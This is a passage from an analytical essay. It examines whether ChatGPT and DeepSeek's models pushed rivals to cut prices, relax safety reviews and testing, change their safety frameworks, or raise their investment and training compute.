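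A baseline like this shows how much of a price change R1 has left to explain. OpenAI released o1-mini on 12 September 2024 and o3-mini 141 days later. At 13-fold a year, the expected fall is

13^(141 ÷ 365) ≈ 2.7

The input price fell 2.7-fold, from $3 to $1.10, which is the fall expected from the trend. The excess (the actual fall divided by the expected one) is 1.0, so the trend alone accounts for the whole change.

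That comparison treats the two models as equally good, but o3-mini was better. According to OpenAI, o3-mini at its medium setting matched o1 in mathematics, coding and science, and it cost 93% less. The table shows the same calculation for other pairs of prices, along with the faster rate that Roodman and Bye found for new levels of performance.

| Comparison | Days | Actual fall | Expected at 13-fold a year | Expected at 75-fold a year |
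|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini to o3-mini | 141 | 2.7-fold | 2.7-fold | 5.3-fold |
| o1 to o3-mini | 45 | 13.6-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.7-fold |
| o3 at launch to o3 after the cut | 55 | 5-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.9-fold |
| o1 to o3 after the cut | 175 | 7.5-fold | 3.4-fold | 7.9-fold |

The price drop from o1 to o3-mini was eight to ten times larger than the trend predicts. R1 can explain little of it, because OpenAI had previewed o3-mini as a small, cheap model a month before R1 came out. OpenAI could still have lowered its profit margin just before launch, but the model's low running costs came from earlier work. A drop larger than the trend shows only that something unusual happened, and linking it to R1 requires other evidence.

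Whether o3-mini was cheaper than expected depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that prices fall 5-fold to 10-fold a year, which would make the drop from o1-mini to o3-mini 1.1 to 1.5 times as large as expected. Epoch AI's earlier study, from March 2025, found rates between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. At that median, o3-mini was more expensive than expected. The March study also compares prices per token and leaves out reasoning models, while the other two account for the number of tokens each model uses.

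The 13-fold estimate has another weakness as a baseline, because it includes prices from after January 2025. If R1 made prices fall faster, the estimate already includes part of that effect, so comparing later price cuts with it would understate R1's influence. The March study mostly avoids this problem, since its latest prices date from 5 February 2025. It found that prices began falling faster after January 2024, a year before R1. Using only data from after that date raised the median rate of decline to 200-fold a year. R1 therefore can't have started the rapid fall in prices, though it may have helped sustain it.

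Gundlach and colleagues also try to separate competition from technical progress. They assume that hosts sell open models at close to cost, so if prices fall faster when closed models are included, that suggests profit margins are shrinking. Their figures imply that competition lowered prices by a further 1.2-fold a year on science questions and 2.5-fold on competition mathematics. Better algorithms contributed about 3-fold a year, and cheaper hardware about 1.4-fold. The estimates are rough, with a 90% range of 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold for the overall fall on science questions. Competition also includes the pressure that OpenAI, Google and others put on each other, so R1 must account for only part of its effect.

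### The o3 cut of June 2025

OpenAI's 80% price cut to o3 is harder to attribute to the trend of falling prices, because it happened in one day and applied to the same model. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro*, edwinarbus (2025) credited improvements to the software that runs the model. VentureBeat (2025) reported that Altman wanted to encourage people to experiment with o3.

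Competition may also have played a part, though more likely from Google than from DeepSeek. *OpenAI cuts o3 model prices by 80% and launches o3-pro today*, from The Decoder, notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro had been much cheaper than o3 at similar performance. Neowin (2025) put Gemini's cost at about a quarter of o3's. The cut brought o3 to $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, which Willison (2025) observed that day was close to Gemini's $1.25 and $10 for shorter inputs. o3 still cost 3.6 times as much as R1, and the cut came nearly five months after R1's release.

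Alternatively, OpenAI may have launched o3 at an unusually high price and then returned to the trend. Between o1's launch in the API and the June cut, the price of OpenAI's main reasoning model fell 7.5-fold, slightly less than the 7.9-fold expected at the faster rate (last row of the table).

Chinese open models may have put more pressure on prices later. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by about 80%, three weeks after launching it. OpenAI again credited greater efficiency, but Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) adds that cheap Chinese models had made it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. R1 was one of many such models by then.

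### The price war after DeepSeek-V2

An earlier DeepSeek model, V2, set off price cuts in China, and the order of events is much clearer in that case. DeepSeek released V2 on 6 May 2024 at 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. Within a week, the start-up Zhipu cut the price of one of its models from 5 yuan to 1 yuan. ByteDance priced its main Doubao model at 0.8 yuan on 15 May. On 21 May, Alibaba cut the input price of Qwen-Long from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan, and Baidu made two of its smaller models free. Tencent followed on 22 May.

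Alibaba cut its price 40-fold 15 days after DeepSeek-V2 was released. Even if prices had been falling at a rate of 75-fold a year, they would have fallen only 1.2-fold in that time. Several companies also cut the prices of models they were already selling, so they could not have been passing on savings from a new model. It is very unlikely that so many companies would have done this in the same two weeks without a common cause.

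V2 probably started the price war, and ByteDance made it much bigger. V2 may not have been the only cause, since ByteDance was launching Doubao to business customers that month and might have chosen a low price anyway. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in July 2024 that ByteDance's price had triggered the cuts by the other large companies. He said DeepSeek had simply calculated its costs and added a small profit, and that the strong reaction surprised him.

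R1 had no comparable effect on American prices. The Chinese companies were selling similar models to the same customers, and the largest of them also wanted to attract business to their cloud services and could afford to lose money on models for a while. In the United States, Google was already cheaper than DeepSeek for general models, and Anthropic kept its customers without cutting prices.

### Whether cheaper models speed up development

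A price cut does not by itself make research cheaper, because what OpenAI pays to train or test a model depends on chips and electricity, not on its list price. Its researchers gain nothing if it lowers that price by accepting a smaller profit. They can do more experiments with the same chips if it finds a more efficient way to run its models, whether or not customers pay less.

The distinction between running a model more efficiently and charging less for it matters for reasoning models, because training them with reinforcement learning requires the model to write huge numbers of answers. Gundlach and colleagues argue that expensive evaluation and training runs slow researchers down. The software improvements behind the o3 price cut could therefore have helped OpenAI develop its next model sooner, even if it had kept the old price. R1 could help competitors in the same way through its published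 methods, but not through its low list price.

Lower prices can still speed up development indirectly by increasing use. After a fivefold price cut, a developer's revenue grows only if customers buy more than five times as many tokens. They may well do so, because cheaper tokens make new uses worthwhile, such as agents that work through long tasks. Token use and chip sales both grew strongly after R1, according to Taboga. Customers have also spent some of their savings on better answers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available model rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, while the price of any given level of performance fell.

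Price cuts can also slow development by reducing the profits that pay for research. Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the Chinese start-up 01.AI, refused to join the 2024 price war, which he said everyone would lose. By early 2025, his company had given up training very large models. The price war was probably not the only reason, since 01.AI had far less money than Alibaba or ByteDance. But a small developer is more likely to run out of money in a price war than a large one, which can cover its losses with other income.

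The largest American developers show no sign of cutting research because of falling prices. In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing power grew about 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. Investors provided much of that money, so the companies did not depend on current profits. Falling prices may even have encouraged them to spend more. Epoch AI found that open models small enough to run on a home computer trail the best models by a year or less. A company whose model loses its advantage so quickly has to keep building better ones or offer something else that customers will pay for.

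The evidence therefore favours the view that cheaper models speed up development, at least among well-funded developers. But that evidence concerns the whole fall in AI prices, most of which was under way before R1. R1 itself affected American prices too little to have changed the pace of development much through revenue or demand. In China, V2 had a large effect on prices, but nobody has shown that the price war made later models arrive sooner.

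## Whether rivals relaxed their safety checks

Launch dates and price lists can't show whether a company became less careful. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment could only choose between Safe and Unsafe, but a real company can become less careful in at least three ways, which news reports tend not to distinguish.

A rival can relax its safety checks by giving reviewers less time. It can also accept more risk, so that a product that would have failed last year's standard passes this year's. Or it can keep the same review schedule and standard but launch against the reviewers' advice.

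| Change | What would show it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Less time for review | Test schedules for similar models, from before and after the rival's release | Better tools or more testers may do the same work in fewer days |
| More accepted risk | Launch criteria from before and after, or a manager telling staff about a new threshold | The company may always have set a lower threshold for that kind of product |
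| Overruled review | The reviewers' recommendation and a record of the decision to launch | Executives may have overruled reviewers just as often before |

As with launch dates, any such change must also have come after ChatGPT or R1 to count as a reaction.

### Google's standards after ChatGPT

Four weeks before ChatGPT's launch, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that it would not be responsible to let people produce AI content in bulk without controls, according to Fortune (2023). Google's leaders were still publicly cautious two weeks after the launch, when Pichai and Jeff Dean said the company had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation, according to TechYes (2022).

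Slides that the New York Times described in January 2023 suggest that Google was relaxing its checks. *Google will recalibrate the risk of releasing AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the main passages. Google had created a fast-track review called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check technology for fairness and ethics to approve AI products more quickly. It also planned to find ways for the teams developing AI to conduct their own reviews, and to "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take.

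Unlike the Green Lane, which concerns time, recalibration concerns how much risk is accepted. Altman wrote on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and called the change a disappointing "six-week development". He was a competitor, but the word is hard to read any other way. He added that OpenAI would accept less and less risk as its models became more powerful.

According to Deccan Herald's version of the article, the slides listed Google's priorities for the planned demonstration of a search chatbot as getting facts right, ensuring safety and getting rid of misinformation. Google set a "lower bar" for other products, where it would try to curb such problems rather than prevent them. That bar was lower than the one for search, but not necessarily lower than the one Google had used in 2021. Only the word "recalibrate" refers to a change over time.

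The slides also don't show how much time the Green Lane saved. A week after the Times article, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) described the route as something Google had "proposed". Nobody has published review times from before and after, so although there is good evidence that Google wanted faster reviews, there is little evidence of how much faster they became. The Inquirer also reported that Meta employees were sharing memos asking the company to approve AI products faster. The memos show what some employees wanted, but Meta may have ignored them.

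In April 2023, Bloomberg reported a more specific change at Google, based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers (reprinted in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, 2023). Google scored each product in several categories to judge whether it was ready for release. In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group that reviewed products that releasing them faster might require some compromises. Child safety still required a score of 100%. On fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, Gennai said a product might not need 99%, and that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough.

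This comes close to the before-and-after threshold in the table, because Gennai, a manager responsible for the standard, told reviewers to expect a lower one and gave the pace of releases as her reason. But she was making a suggestion at a meeting, and Bard's actual scores are not public. The scores also measure readiness, so a drop from 99% to 80% does not mean that 20% of a chatbot's answers would be unfair. The workers said Google's leaders had become more willing to take risks that month, under the "code red", and that the leaders believed the public would forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment.

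Google's reviews had weaknesses before ChatGPT. Google pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in December 2020 and February 2021. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary, except those for research papers, cloud customers and a few sensitive subjects such as biometrics. Still, Google had this weakened system for almost two years without opening its chatbot to the public.

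### The warnings about Bard

Google asked employees to test Bard before releasing it to the public. One called it "a pathological liar", and another reported that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. In February 2023, an employee asked the company not to launch Bard, in an internal message that nearly 7,000 people viewed.

The formal review matters more than these complaints, which are common before a launch and don't always justify stopping one. People familiar with the review told Bloomberg that members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation in March in which they said Bard was not ready because it could cause harm, and that Gennai overruled them. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental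 launch with better safeguards and disclaimers.

The New York Times published a similar account in April 2023. According to the Times, as quoted in Picciano's *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!*, two Google employees whose job was to review AI products tried to stop the launch. They believed the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements.

Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'* reports a more serious claim from an anonymous former employee, that Gennai had edited the reviewers' responses before sending them to leadership. The source also said that some employees, worried by early results, wanted to examine Bard's data but were refused on the grounds that "we are losing to ChatGPT". Gennai defended her decision, saying that Bard was a preview product and that demos did not normally go through those review steps.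 Google said the allegations were old, reflected one former employee's view and misrepresented how it launches AI products.

The Fox Business headline refers to Gemini, but the article describes the review of Bard, which Google later renamed Gemini. The three articles therefore cover a single decision, not three separate cases of Google overruling its reviewers, and their anonymous sources may overlap.

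The accounts agree that reviewers advised against the launch and Google went ahead. They disagree about who decided and what the leaders had read. If Gennai passed on the original warning with more risks added, the leaders knowingly accepted those risks. If she softened it, they may not have known how strongly the reviewers objected. The original and final versions of the evaluation would settle this, but neither is public.

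If someone at Google really made the remark about losing to ChatGPT, it would point specifically to ChatGPT as the cause of the shortcut. But the only witness spoke anonymously about a year later, during a scandal over Gemini's images, and was plainly angry with the company. I give the remark less weight than the December meeting. Bloomberg reported that meeting within months, and Google did not deny the substance in its published reply.

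Google still took some precautions. It gave Bard to testers six weeks before releasing it to the public, used one of its smaller models and kept its child safety requirement in full. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Even if reviewers considered Bard unsafe, it could still have been safer than the chatbots the public was already using, and that comparison may have influenced the leaders who approved it.

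### Microsoft was already in a hurry

The dates of Microsoft's cuts to its ethics staff don't fit a reaction to ChatGPT, though the two are often linked. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the company's ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply Microsoft's general AI principles, had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020. A reorganisation cut it to about seven in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release.

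Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting that John Montgomery, a vice-president for AI, held with the team after that reorganisation. He said there was "very very high" pressure from Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly, and he gave this as the reason for moving much of the team elsewhere. An employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined.

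Platformer does not give the date of the meeting, but it says the team was finally eliminated on 6 March 2023, about five months after these events, so the meeting probably took place in early or mid-October 2022. ChatGPT came out only 96 days before 6 March, so the recording almost certainly predates it. The recording is some of the best evidence in either episode that executives put speed ahead of review, but its timing is evidence against ChatGPT as the cause.

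Two other events support that reading. Microsoft launched an image generator, Bing Image Creator, in a few countries in October 2022. The ethics team had warned in a memo that the tool could copy living artists' styles, and suggested blocking their names. Employees said Microsoft did not do this before the launch, though Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to the memo. The New York Times also reported that in roughly May 2022, ethicists and other employees had warned that a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking.

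The last seven members lost their jobs after ChatGPT's success, but as part of layoffs that affected 10,000 people. Microsoft said it was investing more in responsible AI overall, and it kept a separate office that sets the company's rules on it. In March 2023, Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, and that its lead could be only weeks.

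Schillace's email suggests that Microsoft was already hurrying before ChatGPT succeeded, and that its success made the company hurry more. However, Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and stood to gain from ChatGPT. It told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year in revenue. Its incentive to hurry was the chance to take market share from Google, which it had as soon as OpenAI showed it the new model in the summer of 2022.

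### From months to days at OpenAI

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut safety testing time. Eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to evaluate new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They also said the testing was less thorough and had fewer resources. GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in March 2023, as The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* notes, while testers had days for o3.

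The Financial Times also questioned what OpenAI had tested. OpenAI had promised to test whether its models could be dangerously misused, for example to help with biological weapons, by giving them extra training on specialised data. Such training may bring out abilities that an ordinary test would miss. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini included such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. A former employee also criticised OpenAI for testing earlier versions of a model, known as checkpoints, and then releasing a later one.

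OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automated tests had made evaluation more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could explain part of the reduction, but not why some tests were missing.

METR, an outside organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, spoke on the record about evaluating o3 and o4-mini before their release. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying it did this "in a relatively short time" and with only simple tools for turning the models into agents. METR expected more effort to reveal higher performance. OpenAI disputed that it was compromising on safety.

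o3 also illustrates why testing time and launch dates need separate evidence. It came out months after OpenAI had previewed it to outside safety researchers, yet testers complained of having only days. Both can be true if OpenAI kept changing the model and gave testers the later versions shortly before launch. A delay helps testers only if they have the right version to test.

None of this ties the shorter tests to R1. The Decoder's summary of the article names Meta, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI as the competitors OpenAI wanted to keep up with. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* reports a tester's view that growing demand made OpenAI want to release its models faster. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) does attribute the cuts to OpenAI's desire for a competitive edge, particularly against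 open-weight models from companies like DeepSeek. But that explanation seems to be TechBriefly's own, since the outlet published five days after the Financial Times and doesn't attribute it to any of the eight people.

The comparison with GPT-4 also can't isolate R1's effect, because it spans two years of growing competition. OpenAI's testers were already complaining before R1 existed. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week that spring, although the company denied cutting corners. The sources who told WIRED about lost "experimental rigor" were describing o1, from September 2024. Showing that R1 made things worse would require testing times for several models from late 2024 and early 2025, which OpenAI has not published.

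### Gemini's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, a document describing how a developer built and tested a model. Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had promised such reports at the White House in July 2023, in a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A Google spokesperson told them on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that the report was "forthcoming".

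Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, about three weeks after the launch. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called its safety information "meager", Fortune reported. Google published a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google denied this and said its outside testers had included the British government's AI Security Institute.

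A missing report shows that a company was less open about its testing, not necessarily that it tested less. If Google's statement is true, the company ran its checks and published them late, and none of the three changes in the table would have occurred. Outsiders could not tell without a report. Late publication also removes a useful pressure on the developer, because people cannot object to a poor evaluation before the public starts using the model.

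Google justified the delay in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which states that Google publishes one detailed technical report per model family, after the family becomes generally available. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still called a "preview", although anyone could use it, just as Google had called Bard an "experiment" two years earlier. These labels allowed Google to offer models to the public before meeting the expectations for a finished product. The British lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it.

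Other companies had similar lapses that spring. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research weeks after the launch and published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. Critics also said Meta's report on Llama 4 was too short. The lapses came soon after R1, but the experts Nolan and Kahn interviewed blamed rivalry among large companies in general and did not mention DeepSeek.

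The change of American government could also explain any relaxation of safety checks. Donald Trump took office on the day DeepSeek released R1 and soon withdrew Joe Biden's executive order on AI. In February, his vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that policies for growth should come before safety. Companies had made some of their promises to the Biden administration, which wanted safety reports, and the Trump administration cared much less about those reports. I can't see how the public evidence could separate this effect from R1's.

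### The model that OpenAI tested longer

OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, is the strongest counterexample to the idea that R1 made developers less careful. OpenAI probably decided to release it partly because of R1, but in July 2025 Altman postponed the launch to run more safety tests.

OpenAI also gave gpt-oss extra training in biology and hacking to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it, a kind of test its critics had accused it of neglecting. It concluded that even this version stayed below OpenAI's own threshold for high risk. Outside experts reviewed the method. The delay lasted from 11 July to 5 August, while Chinese companies were publishing strong open models.

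R1 may still have affected the decision in a less obvious way. OpenAI compared the specially trained version's biological abilities with those of existing open models, including an updated R1, and found that releasing the model would add little to what open models could already do. Earlier releases by competitors thus made another release easier to justify. This is a form of the replaceability argument, although OpenAI also tested the model's absolute danger.

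The complaints about o3 still count despite this case, because a company can be more careful with a model it can't withdraw than with one it can update or switch off. But if R1 had made OpenAI less cautious in general, the effect would likely have shown up in the company's direct response to open competition.

### Permission to respond to a less careful rival

Since 2023, leading developers have published safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangerous abilities they will test for and what safeguards each level of ability requires. Some of these frameworks state that a competitor's behaviour may change the requirements, so one company's release could affect how cautious another company has to be under its own framework.

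OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, has the most detailed one. It defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, in areas such as hacking and biological weapons. A High system needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own, but only on these conditions:

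- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to prove it.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause could lead to that, but a rival's release alone would not be enough.

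The condition about overall risk matters because relaxing OpenAI's safeguards could noticeably increase successful misuse or barely change it, depending on whether criminals switch models when they fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 serious attempts to misuse each of two models. OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of the attempts and its rival's stop 50%, so 10 + 500 = 510 attempts succeed. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards so that they stop only 90%, 100 + 500 = 600 succeed, which is 18% more. But if every criminal who failed with OpenAI's model switched to the rival's and kept trying until they succeeded, relaxing OpenAI's safeguards would add almost nothing to the total.

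The framework gives no number for a "meaningful" increase, so OpenAI has to judge that as well as how easily criminals switch. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is weak by itself, since stopping 51% of the attempts would satisfy it. OpenAI could not become the least careful developer, but it could relax its safeguards most of the way to the rival's level. If several companies had such a clause and took an optimistic view of the overall risk, one careless release could lower the standard at all of them.

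OpenAI has not publicly acknowledged using the clause. Because the clause requires an acknowledgement, OpenAI either has not used it or has broken its own rule. The clause also could not have applied to R1, because OpenAI judged in April 2025 that o3 was below the High level, and R1 was weaker than o3.

Under the framework, a rival's release could also influence OpenAI's decisions without a special announcement. When OpenAI's safety advisers decide whether safeguards are sufficient, they must consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases, but it may shorten or redact them, so people outside the company may not know how much a rival's release influenced a decision.

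Anthropic had a similar clause before R1. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was vaguer and stated only that the company's adoption of its measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

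In February 2026, Anthropic went beyond its safety policy's exception for emergencies and rewrote the policy itself. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped the company's commitment to pause by itself if its safeguards were not ready. Anthropic's leaders argued that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors continued. Competition led Anthropic to change a written safety rule, and this is probably the clearest such case on record. But Anthropic was responding to the general state of the race, three years after ChatGPT and one year after R1.

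OpenAI tightened its precautions when it first faced a model near the Critical level. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. The company cited a security incident involving Hugging Face and early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out critical cyberattacks.

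OpenAI also said it would revise the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) connects the revision to that breach. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and still linked to the April 2025 framework, so the clause about rivals was apparently still in force. OpenAI added safeguards even though that clause gave it a written exception when delay was most damaging.

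### Caution as distinct from pace

The evidence that ChatGPT lowered Google's caution is stronger in one respect than the evidence that it moved Bard's launch date. Microsoft's presentation of its new Bing in February 2023 may explain much of Google's hurry in the following weeks, but not a meeting in December 2022 at which a manager suggested a lower score for fairness. Google probably knew that Microsoft was working on something, but ChatGPT was the competitor its employees were talking about.

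ChatGPT therefore likely led Google to accept more risk, helping Bard pass despite its reviewers' objections. It is less clear how long the change lasted. The former employee who spoke to Fox Business said that Google later moved Gennai's team into its compliance and safety departments, and that reviewers began asking about risks to the company instead of risks to users. If this account is accurate, the effect outlasted Bard, but the account comes from a single anonymous source.

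The evidence that R1 led rivals to relax their safety checks is weak. OpenAI's tests were already short before January 2025, Google's lapse concerned publication, and no known document or witness from inside either company cites R1 as the reason for dropping a check. R1 may have added to the general pressure, as any strong competitor would. Its most visible effect on a safety decision was as a comparison that made gpt-oss look less dangerous.

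The two episodes also involved very different risks. Bard's reviewers worried about false, biased or harmful answers, which Google could correct after the launch. OpenAI's testers in 2025 were checking whether its models could help with biological weapons or other catastrophic misuse. The link between a rival's release and reduced caution is therefore best documented in the episode where mistakes were easier to fix. Google's behaviour in 2023 makes it more plausible that a company under pressure would also cut tests for catastrophic risks, but it is not direct evidence that any company did so because of a particular release.

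## Whether investment and technical progress sped up

Google probably opened Bard a few weeks or months early because of ChatGPT, but that brought forward only one release. Extra money and computing power can bring forward every later release too, because a developer with more chips can run more experiments and train larger models, and the revenue from those models can pay for still more chips. If ChatGPT or R1 caused lasting acceleration of this kind, spending or computing power should have grown faster afterwards than the baseline trend. Faster growth wouldn't be proof, though, because other events could also have caused it.

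The effect could take years to appear. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a gigawatt data centre, which uses about as much power as a million American homes, takes about two years to build. Companies can put chips into existing buildings sooner, but some of the money they committed in early 2023 would not have helped train a frontier model until 2024 or 2025.

### Capital spending after ChatGPT

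Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Their capital spending pays for buildings and equipment, including AI chips. The table gives the yearly totals from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The last column shows what the companies would have spent if their spending had kept growing at its 2020 to 2022 average of 28% a year.

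| Year | Capital spending | Change from the year before | At 28% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | – | – |
| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% | – |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% | – |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% | $204 billion |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% | $261 billion |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% | $334 billion |
| 2026 (partly forecast) | $777 billion | +87% | $427 billion |

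Spending fell slightly in the year after ChatGPT's launch. It began to rise steeply in 2024 but did not pass the old trend until 2025. That trend is a weak baseline because it covers only two years of growth, which the pandemic had probably inflated by raising demand for cloud services and online shopping. Spending would have passed a lower trend sooner, but it still did not increase in 2023.

People in the industry often date the surge to ChatGPT. John Dinsdale, chief analyst at Synergy Research Group, told CIO Dive that growth had been particularly strong "since ChatGPT was launched at the end of 2022". According to Synergy's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity*, quarterly capital spending grew by almost 180% in three years, to $142 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Those three years start just before ChatGPT's release, but the figure doesn't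 indicate when during them the growth happened. Vanguard's yearly totals suggest that nearly all of it came after 2023. Synergy's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* treats the eight quarters up to mid-2025 as the "GenAI period", which would put its start in the summer of 2023.

Growth rates measured from GPT-4's release have a similar problem. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* estimates that five companies raised their capital spending by 70% a year after the release, to nearly $500 billion in 2025. The estimate starts in a weak year and has no earlier period for comparison, so it shows how fast spending grew but not whether a launch changed the rate.

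The companies' capital spending rose faster than their revenue. Ramaswamy, in *Big Tech’s Capex Gusher Tops Last Oil Spree*, estimates that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet spent an average of 17.2% of their revenue on capital projects in 2024, up from 12.7% in 2021. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the five companies' cash capital spending had been growing by 70% a year and the cash from their operations by only 23%. If those trends continued, spending would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026, and the companies would then have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing it.

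### The surge in AI chips

Sales of AI chips changed sooner than total capital spending. Epoch AI estimates that the combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, led by Nvidia's new H100, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The chips' performance per dollar stayed roughly the same from the start of 2023 until mid-2024, so the jump in 2023 must have come mostly from buyers spending several times as much on chips.

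The hyperscalers' total spending was flat that year, so they probably paid for many of their chips by spending less on other things. Google had done something similar with its staff, moving people to AI products while cutting jobs. Other buyers, such as start-ups and smaller cloud companies, may account for the rest.

ChatGPT is a plausible cause of the chip surge, since it showed cloud companies that millions of people would use a product that needs such chips. But Epoch AI also names GPT-4, and the H100 was new too. Without ChatGPT's November launch, Bing's chatbot and GPT-4 would have given buyers much the same reason to order chips by March 2023. ChatGPT may therefore have brought the orders forward by a few months. Those orders could still have a lasting effect, even though growth later slowed, because each later year's growth started from a higher level.

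### Training compute

More chips speed up the next frontier model only if developers use them for research and training, and developers use many of them to serve customers instead. A more direct measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of notable models had grown 4-fold to 5-fold a year since 2010. Most of the growth came from higher spending, and the rest came from better hardware.

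Epoch AI checked whether recent models fit the old trend. It started from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with about 3 × 10²³ operations and released in 2020, and calculated how large the biggest model should have been at two later dates.

| Model | Expected at 4-fold a year | Expected at 5-fold a year | Estimated actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

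ChatGPT can't have affected the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI finished in August 2022. Gemini Ultra is a better test, because Google built it after ChatGPT alarmed the company. Its training compute was within the range predicted by the earlier trend. Epoch AI also looked for an acceleration in Google's models and found no decisive evidence of one. As of November 2026, it still estimated that the training compute of frontier language models had grown 5-fold a year since 2020, so this series shows no clear change in growth at the launch of either ChatGPT or DeepSeek-R1.

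However, a moderate acceleration might not show up in the data. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for notable models released after February 2022 grew 4.4-fold a year, but the 90% range runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. A gain of a few months would be even harder to see. If every frontier model since ChatGPT had arrived three months early, then at 5-fold growth a year, the largest model on any given date would have used about 1.5 times as much compute as it otherwise would. That is a small difference when the 90% range for GPT-4's compute alone spans a factor of five.

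A steady trend can also depend on new money. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year. Taboga cites an estimate from Stanford University of about $79 million for GPT-4's computing costs. Three years of growth at that rate would bring the cost to

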